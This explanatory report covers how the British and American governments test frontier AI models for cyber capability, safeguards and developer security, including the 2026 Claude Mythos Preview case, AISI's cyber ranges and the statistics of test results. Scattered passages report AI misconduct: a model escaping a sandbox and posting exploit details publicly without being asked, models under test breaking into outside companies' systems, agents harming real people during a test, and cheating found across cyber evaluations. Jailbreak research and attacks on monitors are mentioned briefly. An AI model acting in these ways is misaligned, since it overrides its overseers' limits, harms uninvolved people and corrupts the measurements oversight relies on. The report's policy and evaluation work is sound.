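# Governments as long-term assessors of frontier AI model security: who tests, who decides, and how this compares with other dual-use technologies

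## What governments test when they assess a model's security

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Such models write and run computer code, and the skill that lets them repair a program also lets them find its weak points and break in. Since 2023 governments have set up offices to examine frontier models, in some cases through pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before customers can use it. This was a specialist concern until 7 April 2026. On that day Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a model so good at hacking that the company would not put it on general sale, and the US Treasury Secretary called in the heads of the big banks to discuss it.

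Six public bodies recur in this history. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science department, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and tests models from all the leading companies. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, leads the classified tests that Executive Order 14409 created in June 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend American civilian networks, including those of federal offices and power grids. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export licensing. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

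### Three meanings of "model security"

A model's security can refer to its cyber capability, meaning its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, for attack or defence. Testers measure this with hacking puzzles and with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack, from gaining initial access to taking full control.

Security can also refer to safeguards, the measures a developer adds to make a model refuse or block harmful uses. The tester acts as a dishonest user and looks for a jailbreak, a way to make the model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

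Model security can also refer to the developer's own security, meaning how well the company protects the model from theft and unauthorised use, and how well it contains the model during tests. The weights, the long list of numbers that makes up a trained model, are the most important thing to protect because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the company's filters.

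When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute, it already distinguished a model's potential for misuse from the security of the system itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed help with cyber-crime under "dual-use capabilities" and put system security under a separate heading, which covered both broken safeguards and "insecure model weights".

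Suppose a company has a model called Heron. On a cyber range, Heron takes over the simulated network in six out of ten attempts. The version for customers refuses all such work, and a team of experienced jailbreakers gets nothing useful out of it in two weeks. But the company keeps the weights on a server that a former contractor can still log in to. Heron does well on safeguards and badly on developer security, and the safeguards give little protection once a thief has the weights, because the thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A weaker model from the same company has the opposite profile. A teenager can jailbreak it in an afternoon, but it never gets past the first machine on the range, so the jailbreak does little damage. Capability determines how much the other two results matter, so it isn't really something a model passes or fails.

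Each examination also needs a different kind of access. Refusals hide what a model can do, so a capability test works best on a version without them. CAISI told Insurance Journal that developers frequently hand over models with reduced guardrails. A safeguards test needs the exact version that customers will use, including its filters. To assess developer security, the assessor also has to look at servers, staff accounts and test set-ups, which companies have more reason to keep private.

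Capability results also show only the minimum a model can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers ran out of time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote in its first year or so, says the institute had "a long way to go" before it could draw out the most that a determined attacker might get from a model. It also says the science was too new to certify any system as safe.

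### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview made this a question for ministers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave access only to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic.

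Anthropic's reason was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

To use a flaw, an attacker also needs an exploit, the working code that takes advantage of it. The largest jump in capability was in developing exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's outer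 defences, so it measured only one stage of an attack on a Firefox user. But the model could also link stages together, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this concerned them most.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic had not trained the model to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. Every developer is pursuing these improvements, so government assessors can't wait for companies to announce that they are building a hacking model.

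Mythos Preview also raised the other two kinds of security problem, misuse and containment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), automatic monitors watched for misuse but did not block it, because blocking would have hindered the defenders the programme was for. The main safeguard was limiting who could use the model. On containment, a tester asked an early version to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, and to send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites.

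Limiting access to approved users also failed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model. They had apparently not used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor.

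Officials moved quickly. At a meeting on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell told bank chiefs to attend to their defences, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). On 15 April two British ministers warned businesses that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). By early May the White House was considering government vetting of new models before release. One option, reported by the New York Times and cited in Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), would have put the NSA and two other security offices in charge. Microsoft, Google and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI the same week. The executive order followed on 2 June.

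Some experts thought all this was overdone. The prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun called it "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier warned against overstating the immediate threat, as The Record reported. The outside evidence favours Anthropic, at least on exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. AISI, which had early access, also found a step up over earlier models, though in a field that was already improving fast.

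### Five tasks, and who can hold them

In April 2026 Anthropic ran most of the tests, judged the results and alone decided who could have the model. Government organisations were among the outside testers. Anthropic's own safety policy had not required this decision, according to a footnote in the System Card, and another developer with the same results could have released the model to everyone. A government that wants a say has to work out which of the five parts of this process it wants.

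| Task | What it involves | Who does similar work in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring capability | Running tests and reporting what the model can do | A laboratory |
| Setting the threshold | Fixing the level of capability at which extra precautions begin | A legislature, ministry or standards body |
| Checking safeguards and company security | Attempting jailbreaks; inspecting how the company guards and contains the model | An inspectorate or auditor |
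| Deciding on release | Allowing, delaying or forbidding it, or limiting who gets access | A regulator |
| Enforcing decisions and hearing appeals | Penalising breaches; reviewing decisions that a company disputes | An enforcement agency; for appeals, a court |

These tasks call for different skills and legal powers, so a body can do one without doing the others. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, doesn't set the legal limit and can't shut down the waterworks. If a regulator shuts it down, the owners can challenge the decision in court.

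Setting a threshold requires a judgment about risk, though it is the task people most easily mistake for measurement. AISI's early account describes a capability threshold as a specific, testable ability that points to a potentially severe risk and should trigger some action. Testers can establish that a model completes an attack in three runs out of ten, but whether that is too many depends on how much risk a country will accept and what it would give up to avoid it. The institute thought governments had a significant role in setting thresholds, and noted that 27 countries and the EU had agreed on this at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

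Britain deliberately gave its institute a narrow role. The 2023 founding paper says that the institute is "not a regulator" and will not be responsible for release decisions. CAISI is in a similar position with less influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The obvious risk of separating testing from release decisions is that even excellent measurements may change nothing.

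### Why governments claim a part

Companies test their own models, and private groups do some testing too, as METR and Epoch AI did with Mythos Preview before its release. The case for a government assessor therefore depends on what it can offer that these testers lack.

To judge whether a model would help an attacker, a tester needs to know what attackers can already do and which targets are weak, and governments hold much of that knowledge in secret intelligence files. The 2023 British paper goes further and says that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. The United States has a taskforce for this purpose, which NIST says drew on more than ten agencies, including the NSA, by May 2026. The argument for government testing is strongest for setting thresholds and interpreting results. It is weaker for the routine running of tests, since a private firm can build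 a cyber range without a security clearance.

Another argument for government testing is independence from the seller. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding it safe enough to sell, and outsiders often can't check its work. Private evaluators depend on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing a legal threat. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". This is a good argument against leaving everything to the companies and the testers they invite, but it gives less support to a government office that also tests by invitation, because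 a company can turn that office away too. Full independence needs a legal right of access, or at least a company that can't realistically refuse.

The harm also falls on people who have no part in the sale, such as a clinic that a criminal uses a model to break into. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, worry most about small businesses, nonprofits and local governments, which have modest defences and no early warning, while the developer may know what its model can do weeks or months before they do. Testing can also harm outsiders. In the summer of 2026, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the test. Neither a developer nor its customers bear the full cost of such damage, which is the usual economic reason for public rules, but this doesn't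 mean the government has to do the measuring itself.

### The case against

Castro (2026) makes the fullest case for the opposing view in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Castro argues that companies develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. The comparison is a bit unfair to testers, since AISI's early plan allowed one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, including the report, and several weeks for the deepest examinations. In practice, the time pressure has mostly fallen on testers, and some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Castro's argument is stronger against mandatory approval, because a company can't release a model while it waits for a decision, however long the testing itself took.

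Waits are longer when there are few staff. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put CAISI's budget at about $15 million in May 2026 and estimated that it needed $84 million to do everything the administration had assigned to it. CyberScoop reported that NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025. The tests are also getting more expensive. One evaluator told Axios that a hard enough test would require buying unpublished vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each and which the North Korean government also bids for.

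Castro also expects politics to drive decisions. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Castro asks how that dispute would have gone if the government could also have held up the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute similarly argues that the next administration inherits a choke point, whoever designed it. Political interference seems the hardest objection to answer, and keeping the assessor purely advisory doesn't fully answer it. CAISI had no power over releases in April 2026, when the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

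Finally, a delay can hurt the people it is meant to protect, because defenders need the same tools as attackers. Around the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 120, but the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The reported grounds were security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". By 2 June the company was expanding access from about 50 organisations to 200, according to A&O Shearman's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Potential defenders had therefore waited about a month, even though there was no formal approval system. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a commentary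 from May, complained that the government was already deciding who could have which model without any orderly process.

Whether a delay helps or hurts depends on who has the model in the meantime. Ball and Frazier, who doubt that the president has the legal power to compel vetting, propose a voluntary window of two or three weeks in which CAISI would test a model and pass any warning to CISA. CISA could then pay for help for exposed organisations. Castro is hostile to approval but also wants Congress to give CAISI more money for testing. Ball and Frazier's plan needs CISA to be ready, but the Institute for Progress found that CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after it came out.

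## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing without power to block

Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview and published the results while CISA was still waiting for access. The institute has worked since 2023 without a legal right to see any model. Of the five tasks, it does the first, measuring capability, and part of the third, by attacking safeguards.

### From safety to security

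In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into a small team, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and told it to hire people who understood the most advanced models. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Hiring went quickly by civil service standards. AISI reported 23 new researchers by February 2024, and by May it had a technical team of more than 30 and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

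The government changed the institute's name to AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than it might seem, because its first technical post, from May 2024, already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and it has continued to study subjects less closely tied to security, such as persuasion and flattery by chatbots.

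AISI's web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, still lists the institute under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But Parliament now has a select committee for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the institute's parent department seems to be changing.

AISI's most important partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, so AISI can draw on people who know what real attackers do, although it is not a secret service itself. AISI tests the models, and the NCSC helps design the hardest tests and turns the findings into advice for businesses. A third body, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, is a partnership between the NCSC and the science department. The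 government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the centre's trials of frontier models in defending public-sector systems.

### Access by consent

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. In practice, several leading developers have cooperated. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025 AISI described its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, and in July 2026 it tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with CAISI.

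The companies also give AISI more access than customers get. AISI has tested models with their safeguards switched off, and it received a second, stronger version of Mythos Preview after publishing results for the first. It has also attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

Companies have reasons to agree to this testing, which gives them a skilled attacker who reports back to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems. A developer would much rather learn of such a technique from AISI than from a criminal. A government's measurement also carries more weight than a company's description of its own product. And a company risks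 little by admitting a tester who can't delay a launch, so AISI's lack of power probably helps it get access. It is therefore hard to know how much access companies would still give if AISI's findings began to reduce their sales.

### From puzzles to whole networks

In its first cyber tests, AISI asked chatbots questions. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, a type of hacking puzzle. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a system with a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Marking is simple because the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

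The puzzles come in four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. For recent models, AISI averages about five runs and limits the text a model may read and write to 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) at the two easier levels and 50 million at the two harder ones. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

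Real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines, which puzzles that test one skill at a time don't reproduce. AISI therefore arranges the machines and flaws on its cyber ranges so that each successful step makes the next one possible. The model starts with access to the network, as if the initial break-in had already happened.

The first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from looking around the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI was cautious about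 what this failure shows, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for the newer version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. The new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Anthropic had kept the same public name for its model, so an assessor who tests a model only once may be describing a version that the company has already replaced.

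Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network. They had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Testers also need to check how a model got its score. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has since released a tool to help testers follow what a model did during a run.

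### How fast capability doubles

To track progress over time, AISI converts puzzle results into hours of human work. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task in a separate collection, and it timed real experts on over a third of those tasks. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

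AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months in some areas. In February 2026 the institute revised its cyber estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

The difference matters to anyone planning rules. Suppose a government wants precautions in place by the time models can do four hours of expert work, and the best model today manages 16 minutes. That is a fifteenfold increase, or 3.9 doublings. The government would have 31 months under the slower estimate and 18 under the faster one. Parliament might pass a law in 31 months, but it would struggle to pass one, set up an office and hire staff in 18.

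Both estimates may already be too slow, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. AISI could not tell whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to cap the models at 2.5 million tokens to calculate a horizon, because without the cap they succeed too often for the calculation to work. The cap keeps models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could get out of them.

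The doubling time estimated before Mythos Preview, 4.7 months, is fairly stable given how few models it is based on. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that runs a similar exercise on general software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. It therefore seems safe to say that the doubling time is months rather than years, but 4.7 is much less reliable as an exact figure. The trend also can't be used to predict when a model will get past a defended network.

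### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range meant to last. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three separate directories of accounts and permissions, for the corporate, management and research sides, so breaking into one doesn't open the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automatic protection runs on the computers. Most importantly, AISI didn't plant a way in, so this range, unlike the earlier ones, was not guaranteed to have a solution.

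The model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but it had no login. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the research side's main administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that can be almost as useful to an attacker as the password itself. AISI gave the model no help beyond stating the goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, reached the goal in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the missing twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according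 to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public version. No human or AI defender was watching, and a break-in that takes 15 hours gives a competent security team time to notice it. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network had no cloud services, which most real companies now use.

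The most awkward condition was a router that AISI had misconfigured, which let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. The design required them to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected internal ones, but they could skip that step. This weakens the claim that the models beat the whole network as designed, but it matters much less for the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range and made no progress, so something substantial had changed between that model and GPT-6 Astra.

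OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety policy, and AISI said its results supported that rating. In a companion piece the NCSC published the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argued that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." But in September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates while real-world attacks had not risen comparably.

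### What ten attempts can show

Headline figures such as "3 of 10" look firmer than they are. If a model has some true success rate, ten runs give only a rough idea of it. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, it contains the true rate about 95% of the time. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

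(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, p is 0.3. The first two terms add up to 0.492, the part after the ± sign comes to 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384. The interval therefore runs from 0.149/1.384 to 0.835/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The same sum for the other results gives this:

| Range and model | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
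| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (May checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview (May checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The first two intervals overlap heavily. If the April and May versions were equally good and nine of their twenty combined runs succeeded, a gap at least as wide as 3 successes against 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The doubled score on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better. It probably was better, though, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the older version never did.

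If a ministry required extra precautions once a model took over The Last Ones in half of its attempts, neither the April nor the May test would settle whether the model had reached that threshold. The April version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the May version in 6 of 10, but both intervals include 50%, so a company could fairly dispute the May result and a worried official the April one.

More runs would give more precise results, and about 100 are enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 100 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, which is very little for a government. Time is a tighter constraint than money. Constantin dates AISI's tests on that model to 10 to 13 November, and with runs lasting 15 hours or more, the institute would need to run many copies of the range in parallel. AISI has released a tool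 that stops testing where results are already stable and concentrates on those that are still uncertain, which should help it learn more in a short testing period.

A better threshold might not depend on the exact success rate, because an attacker can usually try again. Even at the bottom of the April interval, with an 11% chance each time, someone who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about two times in three. For a cheap attack on a poorly watched network, then, testers mainly need to know whether the model can succeed at all, and one unaided success shows that it can. The rate matters more against a well-defended target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Repeated failures are also limited reassurance, because a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 28%.

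Whoever writes the threshold also has to specify the conditions of the test, including the version of the model, the token limit and the starting access. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a company and a regulator using different limits could get different results for the same model. A threshold tied to a particular range will quickly become outdated, since models went from first finishing The Last Ones to beating Zero Energy in about eight months.

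### Influence without authority

The greatest strength of the British arrangement is how much of it is public. AISI publishes its scores along with the number of runs, the token limits and the flaws in its own set-up, including the router problem, so outsiders can redo the calculations, as above, and disagree with the conclusions. It has also been testing models since November 2023, with results on its easier puzzles going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it can compare competing companies' models on the same terms.

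Companies' trust in the institute is harder to judge. It took three years to build, and companies have given the institute access to their most dangerous models with the safeguards off. An incident on 28 July 2026 strained that trust, when agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident in its *Incident Report*, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute cut off access to the models and briefed the NCSC the same day.

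If AISI had thought the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra unwise, it could only have told OpenAI and its own ministers. AISI finished testing on 13 November, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the public did not learn of the Zero Energy result until 1 December. OpenAI did disclose its own "Critical" rating at launch, and the public version had safeguards that the test version lacked. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says only that it expects to test other companies' models in future.

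AISI has been blunt so far, and there is no sign that it has softened a result to stay on good terms with a company. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its way of working, which depends on getting models before release, has been "under threat". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Those calls now come from Parliament. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed separate gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, a power to stop, safety evidence before release and mandatory incident reporting. Separating access from the power to stop is sensible, because Parliament could give AISI a right to see models and still leave release decisions to the companies or to another body. That would protect the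 institute if a company stopped cooperating, without turning its researchers into licensing officials.

The government has been moving more cautiously. In October, Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that ministers intended to change some legislation and make new arrangements for responding to incidents. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) found the government struggling to agree how far any rules should go. On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it made rules alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

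The worry that developers could leave the British market is reasonable, but it applies most to a rule that delays sales until testing is finished. A right of access alone would require roughly what several companies already provide, so it is less clear why they would leave over it. But companies now volunteer early versions, models without safeguards and a look at their internal monitors, and under a legal duty they might provide only what the statute requires.

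## America's CAISI: testing by agreement

The American centre, CAISI, works on much the same terms as Britain's AISI. Developers show it new models voluntarily, and it has no say over their release. But it has far less money than AISI, and in June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

### Three names in three years

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. In August 2024 it signed its first developer agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which made possible the joint tests with AISI later that year. In November 2024 it founded a network of government testers. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU.

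President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the Commerce Department kept the office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers had expected a shift from safety towards faster development. But the centre kept testing models and published an evaluation of those from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

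CAISI got its third name in autumn 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language. It is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with the order.

The centre gained no new powers when it was renamed. Its page on the NIST website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models. It also lists a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It is odd for an office that looks for dangers in American companies' models to also have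 to defend those companies abroad.

### What the companies agreed to

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, so it now had arrangements with five large American developers.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test a model before its public release and again afterwards. The later tests matter because companies keep changing their models, as AISI found when it tested two versions of Mythos Preview under one name. Developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. In July 2026, the centre and AISI tested closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI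 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes. By the day NIST announced the agreements, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

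The companies also benefit. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies can't run tests tied to national security without governments, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that could take over a simulated network, has signed a testing agreement with the centre. No law obliges the company to submit Heron, and NIST's announcement mentions no deadline for doing so and no penalty for refusing. If the company does submit the model and Heron takes over the network again, the centre has no published threshold for judging whether this is too dangerous. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said in May that the centre should publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." If the testers are alarmed, they can warn the company and the rest of the government, but they can't hold up the launch.

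A warning from CAISI may have little effect, even inside government. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to force two Anthropic models offline in June, although the centre is part of that department.

The public can't easily check the terms either. Transformer reports that the department removed the web material on the three new agreements in May without explanation, and Cybersecurity Dive changed its link after NIST's press release disappeared.

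### Inside a standards agency

The centre has some advantages from being part of NIST, which specialises in measurement. NIST runs official time services and supplies reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and its staff are used to asking how far they can trust a measurement.

A plain average score treats every question in a test as equally informative. In its statistical report AI 800-3, NIST instead applied a generalised linear mixed model to results from 22 frontier models on three common tests. This method can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the models, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

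The centre's comparisons of models borrow a related idea from the design of school exams, item response theory. CAISI (2026) used a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its simplest form, with A for the model's ability and D for the task's difficulty, that gives:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

Chess ratings use the same scale. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With 100 more points it succeeds 64% of the time, and with 400 more, 91%. Unlike raw percentages, the scale lets testers compare models that took different sets of tasks, as long as they know how hard the tasks were. The scale works less well with few tasks. The centre and AISI could give the Chinese model Kimi K3 only one test for this purpose, with 41 tasks, and they warned that its overall score was less certain than the others.

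NIST also has good standing with industry, partly because it writes voluntary standards and doesn't fine anyone. Its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 people from companies, government and universities, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). OpenAI has publicly asked for the centre to be strengthened. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, worked with the centre on DualChem, a chemistry test released in October. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government had chosen the subject. The government knew more about the risks than Scale, which contributed its skill in building tests.

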